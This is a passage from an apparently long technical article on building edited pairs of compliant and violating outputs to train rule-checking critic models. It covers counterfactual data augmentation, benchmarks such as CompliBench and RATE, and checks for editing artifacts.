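Changing the training objective is another option. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls the neglect of decisive features that were not edited the "myopia phenomenon". In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that the standard classification loss encourages this neglect, because changing the weight on an edited feature is the easiest way to separate a text from its counterpart. They add a loss that also separates each text from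 unrelated texts with the opposite label, which differ from it in many more features. This gave the best results on three of four unfamiliar datasets for both sentiment and inference, although some gains were slight.

### Edited data compared with more ordinary data

Writing an edit takes work that could have gone into a new example. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, therefore compared three training sets for natural language inference. The first had 1,700 original examples, the second had those examples plus their edits (8,300 in total), and the third had 8,300 unedited examples. They trained RoBERTa on each set and tested it on MNLI.

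Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but adding the ordinary examples helped just as much. One likely reason is that the edited set was less varied, since an edited text repeats most of its original. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, while the ordinary set contained about 60,200. Joshi and He found that edited inference data had an advantage on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. BERT gained half a point from the edits, while RoBERTa, which has more pretraining, lost almost four.

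The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. In inference data, a hypothesis containing "not" or "no" usually contradicts its premise. One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct answer. Huang and colleagues' model did worse on this test when trained with edits than when trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Joshi and He found the same problem, with 49.6% accuracy after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Editing had raised the share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation, presumably because adding "not" is an easy way to write a contradiction.

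The results for sentiment and inference may differ because words such as "excellent" and "awful" mean much the same thing in reviews of almost anything, so edits that draw attention to them are useful on other datasets, whereas one sentence can contradict another in many more ways. Judging a reply against a written rule is closer to inference, so the null result for inference is more relevant to critics. However, that result comes from small models and crowdsourced edits, and performance was measured on a different dataset, where balancing a particular cue may matter little.

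Results from 2026 are still mixed, even when language models write the edits. *Macro* (2026) compared several sources of edits on two multilingual topic-classification datasets. Only its own method improved accuracy on both, while edits from simple prompting lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, validated edits raised accuracy on the ordinary test from 87.2% to 88.4%, a much smaller gain than on edited pairs. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* reports that edits in several languages made inference models more robust in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, but not in English.

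### What it takes to balance every word

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues ask when edited texts are free of single-word cues on their own, without the originals to offset them. They model bias as selective rejection. Whoever collects the data starts from a balanced source but discards compliant texts containing a certain feature with probability r, so that:

p(violation | feature) = 1 / (2 − r)

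The 90% figure for apologies corresponds to r = 8/9. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce r, and it makes weak cues easier to detect. A word that goes with violations 52% of the time is indistinguishable from chance in 100 texts but stands out in 10,000.

Next, someone edits randomly chosen texts and labels the results by hand. Among the edited texts that contain the feature, let e be the share in which the edit introduced it, and s the share in which the edit changed the label. The chance that the feature marks a violation is now:

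(1 − r(s − es + e/2)) / (2 − r)

This equals one half only if r(1 − e)(1 − 2s) = 0, which leaves three routes to balanced data:

- r = 0. The original data had no bias.
- e = 1. Every text that now contains the feature gained it through the edit. For this to hold for all features, editors would have to add every word to the texts that lack it, which makes no sense for language.
- s = 1/2. Half of the edits change the label and half leave it alone.

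None of these routes applies to the apology twins. Every edit changes the label without changing the apology, so s = 1 and e = 0, and the formula gives 10%, the same as in the table of twins. The twins become balanced only when combined one for one with the originals.

Gardner and colleagues checked the theory on two of the expert-written contrast sets. Almost no word was linked to the answer more strongly than chance would explain in the edited BoolQ questions, where the median word had an s of 0.43. The links between words and labels were about as strong as in the originals in the edited IMDb reviews, where every edit changed the label.

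The proof assumes that the presence of each word, the chance of its being edited and the chance of a label change are all independent. Human edits violate this assumption, because an editor inserts "not" to change the label. If 100 refund replies start with no bias and an editor corrects every violating one by inserting "not", the data should be balanced under the r = 0 route, but "not" now appears only in compliant replies. Gardner and colleagues accept that human editors can't meet the assumptions and treat the result as guidance. They advise changing the label in about half of the edits, keeping label changes unrelated to the choice of words, and monitoring the word statistics as the data comes in.

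Even perfectly balancing single words across labels would leave other shortcuts. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives the example of four training phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, yet a model can classify all four phrases correctly by memorising the word pairs, and will then misjudge "not very good". Balancing every combination of words would remove such shortcuts, but it would also leave the model nothing to learn from.

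A word can also be balanced across labels and still be relevant. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example of "not", which can be equally common in positive and negative reviews and still reverse the meaning of each review it appears in. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes such words from irrelevant ones by how often changing a feature would change the label (its necessity) and how often adding it would produce the label (its sufficiency). An apology scores low on both. "Qualifies for a refund" is necessary to the violation in the refund reply but not sufficient, since the same words are correct within the 30-day limit. Word counts can't distinguish these cases, so whoever builds the pairs has to use the rule to decide which features matter.

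### Edits of similar size can change different words

Limiting the size of the edits is not enough, because the benefit depends on which features they change. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) describes an automatic editor built to explain a classifier's decisions. The editor masks the words that most affect the classifier's output, fills the gaps using a language model conditioned on the opposite label, and searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction.

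On 76 IMDb reviews where the experts' edits also flipped the classifier's prediction, those edits amounted to 14.9% of a review's length on average, and the automatic editor's amounted to 17.9%. But the automatic editor changed only about 30% of the words that the experts had changed. Some disagreement is expected, since two crowdworkers editing the same review also changed few of the same words.

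Like iFlip, the automatic editor aims to flip a classifier's prediction instead of the correct label. In one positive review, it flipped the prediction to negative by changing little more than the rating, from 7/10 to 4/10. Across the smallest edits, ratings were among the words it replaced most disproportionately, which showed that the classifier often relied on the score instead of the text. Such edits are useful for finding shortcuts, but Ross and colleagues warn that training on them without checking them could reinforce the classifier's biases.

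## How rejected and corrected pairs are built

To build a pair for a critic, the builder has to pick a suitable output, edit it, check the result and record what changed. The edit alone is not enough, because an editor that aims only to flip the verdict may change the wrong words.

### From a seed output to a recorded pair

Take the compliant reply to the customer with the 40-day-old ticket, "Thanks for getting in touch. Your ticket does not qualify for a refund." Turning it into a pair takes five steps:

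1. Choose a seed output and a rule that applies to it. A reply about baggage is a poor seed for the refund rule, because breaking the rule would mean changing the subject.
2. Edit the output. Here the editor replaces "does not qualify" with "qualifies".
3. Confirm that the label flipped, by checking the new reply against the purchase date and the 30-day limit. If the ticket were 20 days old, the same edit would repair a violation instead of creating one.
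4. Confirm that the rest is intact. The greeting and tone should be the same, and the edit should not have broken a second rule.
5. Record the rule and the location, which here are the identifier of the 30-day rule and the phrase "qualifies for a refund".

A program can do some of the checking if the editor marks each change. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) built training data for models that find and correct errors in answers about company finances. They started with answers that the source document supported and had language models insert errors of six kinds, such as wrong dates, wrong amounts and unverifiable claims. For each replacement, tags hold both the old and new words. In one example, the editing model changed a bond's due date from September 2018 to August 2008 and added a sentence claiming the money had gone to confidential environmental projects.

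Because the tags keep both versions, a program can test whether the text changed and whether undoing the edits restores the original. Models often fail these tests. Tan and colleagues examined ten examples from each of six models and found that Llama 4 Maverick made seven errors that no program could fix, where it nested the tags wrongly or changed text outside them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemma 2 made one such error each.

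None of these checks compares the edited answer with the source document. An edit that changed "$19.5 million" to "$19,500,000" would pass them all and be labeled an error in the data, although the answer would still be correct. To confirm that the label flipped, a person or system has to apply the rule that the critic is meant to learn.

Some violations also have no words to mark. If a rule requires an agent to transfer a caller to a person and the agent keeps talking instead, the violation is the missing transfer. The record can mark only the turn where the transfer should have happened.

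### Inserting a violation or repairing one

The refund example puts a violation into a compliant reply. A builder can also start with a violating reply and repair it.

People inserted bugs into code by hand to make training data for CriticGPT. A builder who inserts a violation already knows which rule it breaks and where, having chosen both. Insertion also works for rules that models rarely break. But the editor's choices determine which violations the data contains and in what proportions. For example, wrong dates make up 31% of the errors in the larger FRED dataset, which has 36,000 examples. That share reflects how Tan and colleagues generated the data and may not match how often models get dates wrong.

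Repair starts with a violation that a model produced in ordinary use, along with the conversation that led to it. But someone has to find the violation first, so the kinds that reviewers overlook never enter the data. Someone also has to work out which rule the output broke and where, and some violations can't be fixed with a small edit.

As with the revised film reviews, traces of editing could reveal the verdict. They appear in the rejected output when a violation was inserted, and in the corrected output when one was repaired. Building half the pairs each way would balance this cue if insertions and repairs left similar traces, but that is unlikely when, for example, a weak model inserts the violations and a strong one repairs them.

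### CompliBench: changing the rule and regenerating the reply

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) inserts violations by changing the instructions of a simulated customer-service agent instead of editing the text directly. The agent then breaks the original rule by following the new one.

Yang and colleagues start with guidelines from real companies, which a language model expands into a larger pool for airlines, healthcare and insurance. The model then writes variants of each guideline that are incompatible with it. After seeing the model's early mistakes, they added two constraints. A variant must change something visible in the text, such as which question the agent asks, and not only the style. Obeying the variant must also break the original guideline. If the guideline is to offer at most three options, "offer only two" is not a valid variant, because an agent that offers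 two still complies.

One way to find violations that are hard to detect is to take an existing conversation, replace one guideline with a variant, and have the agent write its reply again. One model judge compares the old and new replies to confirm that the agent's behaviour changed. A second judge checks the new reply against the original guideline, and the variant passes only if this judge does not detect a violation. If no variant passes, a model revises the variants using the judges' feedback, for up to three rounds.

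The final dialogues are new conversations. Yang and colleagues replace 30% of the steps in the agent's workflow with variants, and a simulated customer steers the conversation towards situations where those variants apply. Another model tracks which guideline governs each turn. If that guideline is a variant, the turn automatically gets the label "violation", so the violated rule and the location of the violation are already recorded. Several judges check that the agent followed its instructions, and the agent rewrites any turn that fails.

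The benchmark has 318 dialogues, which average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. For every turn, the tested model must name the guideline that applies and decide whether the agent broke it. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,400 instances from the airline domain. GPT-5, given the correct labels, wrote the reasoning that the small model learned to imitate. Each cell below gives the percentage of conversations in which the model judged every turn correctly, then the percentage of violating turns it flagged.

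| Model | Healthcare (111 dialogues) | Insurance (122) | Airline (85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.1 / 94.8 | 51.3 / 95.3 | 49.1 / 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 45.7 / 88.7 | 39.4 / 86.6 | 51.5 / 88.5 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 36.5 / 80.5 | 40.4 / 86.3 | 41.2 / 82.3 |
| GPT-5 | 28.4 / 77.7 | 30.0 / 83.9 | 47.3 / 81.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 1.8 / 26.0 | 1.7 / 32.0 | 1.2 / 28.2 |

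The whole-conversation score is strict. If mistakes were independent, a model that got 97% of turns right would get only about 60% of 17-turn conversations completely right.

The fine-tuned model beat GPT-5 on whole conversations in all three domains. It trailed Gemini 3 Pro in healthcare and insurance, the two domains missing from its training data, but it still improved greatly there. The same pipeline produced the training and test dialogues, so some of that improvement may come from having learned how the pipeline writes violations.

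Swapping guidelines can also produce violations that are hard to detect because the agent's behaviour resembles a different guideline. Yang and colleagues examined 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed and found that it had matched the turn to such a guideline in 180 of them.

These results support inserted violations as training data, but they don't test minimal pairs, because the final dialogues have no compliant versions. Two replies to the same conversation exist only during the search for variants, and even those aren't minimal edits of each other, because the agent writes the second one from scratch and can change every word. For example, if the only change to a chatbot's guidelines were a refund limit of 60 days instead of 30, "Thanks for getting in touch. Your ticket does not qualify for a refund" might become "Great news! I've started your refund." The judge that compares the replies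 is told to ignore wording and tone, so it would accept this.

### CLAIR and HelpSteer3: revising a flawed reply

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced CLAIR in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* as a way to build pairs of better and worse replies for training chat models. One model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct in their work, answers a prompt, and a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, revises the answer. They instructed GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher and "minimally improve" a student's answer, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, while copying everything that needed no correction. They started with 32,000 prompts and kept about 29,000 pairs after dropping revisions that were badly formatted or changed the length too much.

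They compared these pairs with three other kinds. In the table, overlap is the number of distinct tokens (words or parts of words) that appear in both replies, divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one reply into the other.

| How the pair was made | Overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it (CLAIR) | 43.1% | 1,108 |
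| Two answers from Llama, ranked by a judge | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Llama's answer and a fresh one from GPT-4 Turbo | 24.4% | 1,607 |
| Answers from two other models, ranked by a judge | 18.1% | 1,203 |

Two separate attempts by Llama were nearly as similar to each other as an answer and its "minimal" revision, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe CLAIR's lead in similarity as wide. The prompt probably explains much of this, since a reviser told to make a reply clearer, more correct and more engaging has reasons to change almost any sentence. To produce training pairs for a critic, the reviser would need instructions to fix one violation and change nothing else. Otherwise the critic could identify the corrected output by its better writing.

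The closer pairs may still have helped to train Llama itself. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried five training objectives with each kind of pair. On one version of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, Llama gained up to 7.65 points from CLAIR pairs and up to 2.45 from pairs with a fresh GPT-4 Turbo answer. The gap was much smaller on a later version, where the best gains were 5.95 and 5.05.

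In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five human annotators wrote feedback on each reply, and different annotators then edited the reply using the feedback of the three who agreed most. The dataset has 14,461 edited replies. It leaves out replies that most annotators rated perfectly helpful, which needed no edit, and those rated not helpful, which needed a complete rewrite. A critic dataset built this way would lack violations where the model answered a request it should have refused entirely.

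The average change in length depended on the subject. Replies to general questions grew by 34 characters on average, from about 1,700, but the standard deviation was 758, so many edits added or removed whole paragraphs. Replies about coding grew by 782 characters, or 35%, probably because the editors added comments and covered more cases. A critic trained on pairs with a difference like that could use length to tell corrected replies from rejected ones.

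Early in Wang and colleagues' project, editors often ignored the feedback and changed what they personally disliked. When the researchers checked samples of these disagreements, the feedback writers were usually right. In one example, the feedback on an answer about destination weddings objected to a generic point in a list. A good edit removed that point and left the other wording alone. A bad edit also removed a second point and added a remark about vendors' prices and a closing paragraph on marriage law. Wang and colleagues used pairs of good and bad edits to train a model to tell them apart. A builder of critic data could use a similar model to check whether an editor had changed only the violation.

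The feedback is a loose record of why each reply changed. Wang and colleagues had a model compare each comment with the editor's own summary and drop the comments that the editor seemed to have ignored. An average of 2.3 comments per edit remained, so the two replies in a pair often differ by several faults. Training a critic for a single rule requires pairs that differ by only one.

A model trained to make small edits can learn to return the text unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that their editing model did this with about 30% of replies before they trained it further with rewards for good edits. They suspect it learned to copy because most of each human-edited reply repeats the original.

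### Choosing which pairs to keep

A builder can make more pairs than needed and filter them with a model. One filter keeps a pair only if an independent model agrees with its labels, which is the idea behind the audited pairs of Zangooei and colleagues. This removes many edited replies that are labelled as violations but still comply. It also removes real violations that the model fails to recognise, so the remaining pairs are easier. CompliBench instead keeps a variant only when the compliance judge misses the violation.

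Suppose an editor tries to insert violations into 100 replies and succeeds in 90. The table shows what each filter keeps if the judge is equally accurate on violating and compliant replies.

| Judge's accuracy | Keep if the judge sees a violation | Keep if the judge sees none |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 real, 2 false | 18 real, 8 false |
| 90% | 81 real, 1 false | 9 real, 9 false |

The second filter keeps the subtle violations, but it also keeps false ones, which are replies that actually comply. A more accurate judge increases the share of false violations among the replies kept, because it misses fewer real violations and correctly passes more of the replies that comply.

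A human expert agreed with CompliBench's compliance judge on 84 of 100 sampled variants. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the variants that passed the judge were real violations. One published example looks doubtful. The guideline was to transfer callers seeking compensation for a damaged mobility aid to "a human agent or claims workflow". When a caller reported a damaged wheelchair, the agent began taking the claim itself. The benchmark counts this as a violation, but GPT-5 judged it compliant because the agent had started a claims workflow, which seems a reasonable reading.

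Such cases are probably a small minority. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 91 to 95% of the labelled violations. It also got both the guideline and the verdict right on 88 to 92% of compliant turns, so it was not just flagging everything.

The grammar pairs in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (November 2026) provide direct evidence about the filter that requires agreement. About 20 people judged each of the 348 English pairs, and 12 judged each of the 1,693 French pairs. For 19 English pairs and 112 French pairs, at most half of the people chose the sentence labeled "acceptable".

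Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then chose between the same sentences. On the English pairs, they agreed with the human majority 94 to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9 to 20% of the pairs whose label people had rejected, while a single person caught 47%. When most labels are right, a validator can reach high agreement with people by nearly always accepting the label. Asking the models to rate each sentence separately caught more of the rejected labels but also flagged many good pairs.

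The researchers then tested ten open models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their main filter flagged a pair unless Gemini had rated the "acceptable" sentence higher. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models' average accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on flagged pairs than on the rest. Removing all flagged pairs raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random left it unchanged. The filter removed 426 French pairs, but people had rejected the labels of only 85 of them, and it missed 27 other pairs whose labels people had rejected. On Dutch pairs, the same procedure gave a smaller accuracy gap between flagged and unflagged pairs, at 13.4 points.

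Pairs that people disagree about are also harder for models. Pairs flagged by a single person were 13.7 points harder than other pairs, so only part of the gap is specific to model validators. The researchers suspect that the rest of the gap comes from learning from similar text, but they did not test this.

These figures come from grammar and fairly small models, so they may not carry over to critics. If the same bias exists there, filtering would remove some of the subtlest violations from both the training data and the tests. The researchers recommend sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them. That would also suit CompliBench's filter, since people could review the cases the judge misses and decide which ones really break the rule.

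## What an edit changes besides the violation

Suppose a chatbot writes "thanks for getting in touch. your ticket does not qualify for a refund", and a language model edits the reply to break the refund rule. The editor might return "Thanks for getting in touch. Your ticket qualifies for a refund." This edit inserts the violation but also fixes the capitals. Fixing the capitals is an off-target change, meaning a change to anything other than the property the edit was supposed to alter. Editors also make off-target changes to grammar, length and tone.

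If the editor inserted every violation in the data, tidy capitalization would mark the outputs to reject, and a critic that relied on it would approve violations the chatbot wrote itself with untidy capitalization.

### How far models over-edit code

Off-target changes are easiest to measure in code, where researchers can know the smallest possible repair in advance. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python functions that worked and put one or two small bugs into each. Reversing the bugs is then the smallest repair. Half of these repairs change a single token, and none touches more than two lines. The researchers asked frontier models to fix the functions and calculated:

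excess = d(model's repair, buggy code) − d(smallest repair, buggy code)

Here d is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Among repairs that passed the tests, the excess averaged 0.195, so the models unnecessarily changed roughly a fifth of the code. In one function with a one-line bug, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60.

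Zhu and colleagues then sorted the 530 most over-edited repairs from five frontier models into overlapping categories. Each repair had an excess of at least 0.5.

| Category | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Added broad validation, checks or fallbacks |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Solved the task again instead of patching the code |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Changed the outputs, side effects or handling of inputs |
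| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Added plotting or reporting |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Added backup resources or hardcoded data |

The shares describe the worst repairs, not typical ones. Some large edits were legitimate alternatives. A human annotator audited 100 such repairs and found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of the cases they could decide.

If repairs like these served as corrected outputs, a critic could learn to pass any function that begins by validating its inputs. Contract drift could cause a different problem, because changing what a function returns may break a second rule.

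Instructing models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced the average excess to 0.131, two-thirds of its level without the instruction, and raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points. Larger models and more reasoning did not reliably reduce the excess.

Training an editor can further reduce excess changes. A small Qwen3 model trained to imitate minimal repairs fixed 93.2% of bugs of familiar types but only 45.8% of new types. With reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests and penalised large edits, the same model fixed 78.2% of the new types with an excess of 0.050. But this method needs an automatic test of whether a repair works, and builders rarely have one for a written rule.

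### RATE: comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) dealt with off-target changes in *RATE*, which measures what reward models respond to. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers, for example, is an unreliable way to measure how much a reward model favours length, because the long answers may also be more careful. Lengthening each answer and comparing it with its original avoids that problem but adds the effect of the editor's other changes to the measurement. GPT-4o, which wrote the rewrites, nearly always corrected typos regardless of what it was supposed to change.

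One of their examples is a short, uncapitalised answer about video game controls. The original scored 0.117, a longer rewrite scored 0.155, and a version of that rewrite shortened by GPT-4o scored 0.147. Most of the gain remained after the shortening, so it probably came from the clean-up. Comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated length effect of only 0.007, whereas comparing the original with the longer rewrite gives 0.038.

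RATE averages this second comparison over many answers. Let R be the reward, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of answer y in which the attribute is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). The difference for each answer is:

if y has the attribute: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

if y lacks the attribute: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the editor makes the same off-target changes, on average, in both directions. It must be as likely to fix typos when it shortens an answer as when it lengthens one. The second is that the reward is a sum of two separate parts:

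R = g(attribute, unchanged aspects) + h(aspects the editor may change)

The difference between an original and its rewrite is the change in g plus the change in h, and the change in h is the bias. When both texts are rewrites, h has the same average in each, so it cancels and only the change in g remains. The second assumption would fail if, for example, a reward model penalised typos only in long answers.

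Reber and colleagues tested the method on an effect they knew should be close to zero, the effect on the reward of beginning a film review with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. As they added more typos, comparing originals with rewrites gave an increasingly negative estimate, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. One review with typos scored −7.6, while its rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite both scored −5.6.

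For leading reward models of 2024, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a comparison of averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. NCSOFT had designed one of the models to reduce several biases, including length bias. By RATE's measure, that model had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

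The same procedure could produce training pairs for a critic. An editor changes a compliant reply to break the rule, then edits the result to comply again. The second and third versions form the pair, so both have been edited. If a second pass polishes the text more than the first, the builder can start half of the chains from violating replies, so that twice-edited text is equally common among rejected and corrected outputs.

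The first assumption is the weakest. If an editor adds "Unfortunately" whenever its correction denies a refund and removes it whenever the correction grants one, the word's presence or absence will distinguish the corrected output from the rejected one, however many times the editor rewrites the reply.

The later paper *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to make pairs that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The choices of reward models and LLM judges conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Fine-tuning reward models on examples where the exaggerated version was the rejected one reduced the average conflict to 32.5%, with little effect on a general benchmark. But the paper's sample pair for length also differs in jargon. The short answer mentions stronger muscles, while the long one refers to "muscular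 fortification" and cortisol levels and adds advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day. If an editor adds jargon when it lengthens a text and removes it when it shortens one, a second rewrite can't cancel the change in jargon.

### Image detectors that learned the editor's trace

The clearest controlled evidence that a model can learn to recognize traces of the editing tool, instead of the intended change, comes from images. In inpainting, a model fills in a chosen region of a photograph. Most current systems compress the whole picture into a smaller numerical form, generate the new region there, and decode the result into pixels. Decoding redraws the entire picture, so it leaves a faint trace even where nothing was supposed to change.

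Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, removed this trace by restoring the original pixels everywhere outside the generated region, a step they call inpainting exchange. The generated content stays unchanged, so a detector that recognises it should still flag the picture. They made 30,000 sets, each with a real photograph, an inpainted version and an exchanged version. The generated region typically covered about 4% of the picture.

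Existing detectors mostly failed on the exchanged images. The accuracy of one, Corvi2023, fell from 94.2% to 55.4%, and that of two commercial services fell from above 90% to about 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Pasting might have affected the detectors in some other way, so Nebioglu and colleagues also varied the components separately. The table shows how often Corvi2023 classified each kind of image as fake.

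| Image | Called fake |
|---|---|
| Real photograph | 1% |
| Real photograph, compressed and decoded | 91% |
| Inpainted image with the real content pasted back into the region | 88% |
| Ordinary inpainted image | 89% |
| Exchanged image | 11% |

The detector flagged photographs with no generated content at all, provided they had been through the decoder.

Nebioglu and colleagues then trained four detectors of their own, once on ordinary inpainted images and once on exchanged ones. Each cell gives per cent accuracy on ordinary images, followed by accuracy on exchanged images.

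| Detector | Trained on ordinary | Trained on exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.4 / 59.8 | 68.8 / 75.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.3 / 55.7 | 74.5 / 71.2 |
| EfficientNet | 95.2 / 56.7 | 67.6 / 67.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.9 / 60.3 | 64.4 / 63.0 |

Two detectors trained on ordinary inpainted images exceeded 97% accuracy on such images, but none trained this way got above 60.3% once the trace was gone. Detectors trained on exchanged images transferred better, with 64 to 75% accuracy on ordinary inpainted images, because they had to use the generated content, which both kinds of image contain.

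The accuracies somewhat overstate the failure. CLIP trained on ordinary images had an AUROC of 0.825 on exchanged ones, so it usually rated an exchanged image more likely to be fake than a real one. It had learned something about generated content, but its threshold for calling an image fake suited the much stronger trace, so it classified most exchanged images as real.

Training EfficientNet on an equal mix of ordinary and exchanged images raised its accuracy on exchanged images from 56.7% to 68.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 88.8%. On exchanged images from an inpainting model not represented in its training data, its accuracy was only 57.8%.

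Editing text is only partly like editing an image. A language model that retypes a whole reply to change one phrase can leave traces anywhere in it, much as an image generator's decoder alters the background even when it should stay the same. Unlike the decoder, though, the language model can copy a word exactly, which leaves no trace. Signs of editing are also no evidence that a reply breaks a rule, whereas signs that a picture has been through an image generator are some evidence that part of it is fake.

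The closest result for text concerns chat models, not critics. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six small models to prefer safe replies, using pairs from different sources. In one version, GPT-4o wrote every preferred reply and the model under training wrote every rejected one. A simple linear classifier could easily tell the two apart, and the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. Models trained on these pairs were among the worst at resisting attempts to elicit harmful answers. The safest models were trained on pairs in which the model had written both replies and a reward model had ranked them.

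This fits the idea that the models had learned to recognise the author. But a model may also learn better from text that resembles its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

### Remedies and what they cost

The closest equivalent to inpainting exchange is to copy the unedited text verbatim. The editor returns only the phrase to replace and its replacement, and a program makes the substitution, so nothing outside the phrase can change. However, some violations don't fit into one phrase, and the new words may clash with the grammar or tone around them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a looser form of editing to explain reward models. A language model first extracts the passages that show a behaviour, and the editor changes only those unless the answer would otherwise be incoherent.

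Editing both members of a pair, as in the RATE procedure, allows larger changes. The expense is modest, since Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o. Label errors are a bigger problem. If each edit produces the intended verdict 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both labels are right in only 81% of pairs. The critic also trains entirely on edited text, although it will have to judge unedited replies.

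A third remedy is to write one template with a slot, then fill the slot once with the error and once with the fix. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of this kind, called Hindsight Twins, for training image generators. In its example, a user asks for four brown monkeys and the generator draws three. A vision-language model acting as critic writes a more explicit prompt that also puts the monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. A generator that learns from the whole prompt learns the sunset as well as the number.

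With Hindsight Twins, the critic leaves a slot where the number belongs. Filling it with "four" gives the corrected prompt, and filling it with "three" gives a twin that describes the faulty picture. The generator learns from the difference between its own predictions, v, for the two prompts:

v(template with "four") − v(template with "three")

The log and the sunset are in both prompts, so their effects largely cancel. To test this, Li and colleagues told the critic to add sunset light to every revision. Under two other methods that used the critic's full rewrite, 82% to nearly 100% of the trained generators' images showed a sunset. With Hindsight Twins, 1.2 to 2.4% did, about the same as before training, and the generators also followed prompts more accurately than before.

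When Li and colleagues restored just a quarter of the rewrite's unwanted effect to the training target, the sunsets came back, appearing in 95.4% of one generator's images. This suggests that training data needs a stricter standard than measurement does. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate LLM judges, requires only that unintended effects be small compared with the intended one. But a model in training may still learn a small effect if it always points in the same direction.

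The text encoder represents each word in the context of the others, so changing "four" to "three" also slightly alters its representation of "log", even though that word is the same in both prompts. Li and colleagues copied the representations outside the slot from one prompt to the other, which reduced sunsets from 4.7% to 2.0% on one generator. A critic probably doesn't need this step, because any such shift depends on the words in the slot, which the critic has to read anyway.

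For the refund rule, the template could be "Thanks for getting in touch. Your ticket ___ for a refund", with "qualifies" and "does not qualify" as the two fillings. The rest of the reply has to suit both, so it can't include "Unfortunately" or "Enjoy your refund". Real replies often contain these phrases, so the pairs become less natural. Neither a template nor verbatim copying stops a critic from relying on the words in the slot, such as "not".

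### Two checks on the finished pairs

The first check is to train a classifier to predict the verdict without the rule. For the refund data, the purchase date should be withheld too, leaving only the reply. Half the replies are violations, so the classifier should score about 50% on new pairs. A higher score means it can predict the verdict from the wording alone, as word-count models did on several compliance benchmarks. The cause could be the editor's habits or phrases that appear in the data with only one verdict.

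Both members of a pair must be on the same side of the split between training and test data. If they are separated, a classifier that has memorized the training reply will tend to give the nearly identical test reply the same label, which is always wrong because the two have opposite labels. That could pull the score down towards 50% and hide a real cue.

The second check is to train a classifier to tell edited text from unedited text. The two groups need the same mix of verdicts, or the classifier might detect the violation instead of the editing. The RATE procedure supplies such examples, because the first and third versions of a reply have the same verdict but only the third has been through the editor. Another option is to hide the edited phrase and test whether the editing can be detected from the rest. Nebioglu and colleagues did this with images, giving a simple classifier only the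 background. The classifier separated real from inpainted images with an AUROC of 0.941, and real from exchanged images with an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

Recognisable editing matters only if it is associated with the verdict. Let a be the classifier's accuracy, assumed equal on edited and unedited text, and let q be the share of pairs in which the edited member is the rejected one. A critic that flags everything that looks edited will be right this often:

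q·a + (1 − q)(1 − a)

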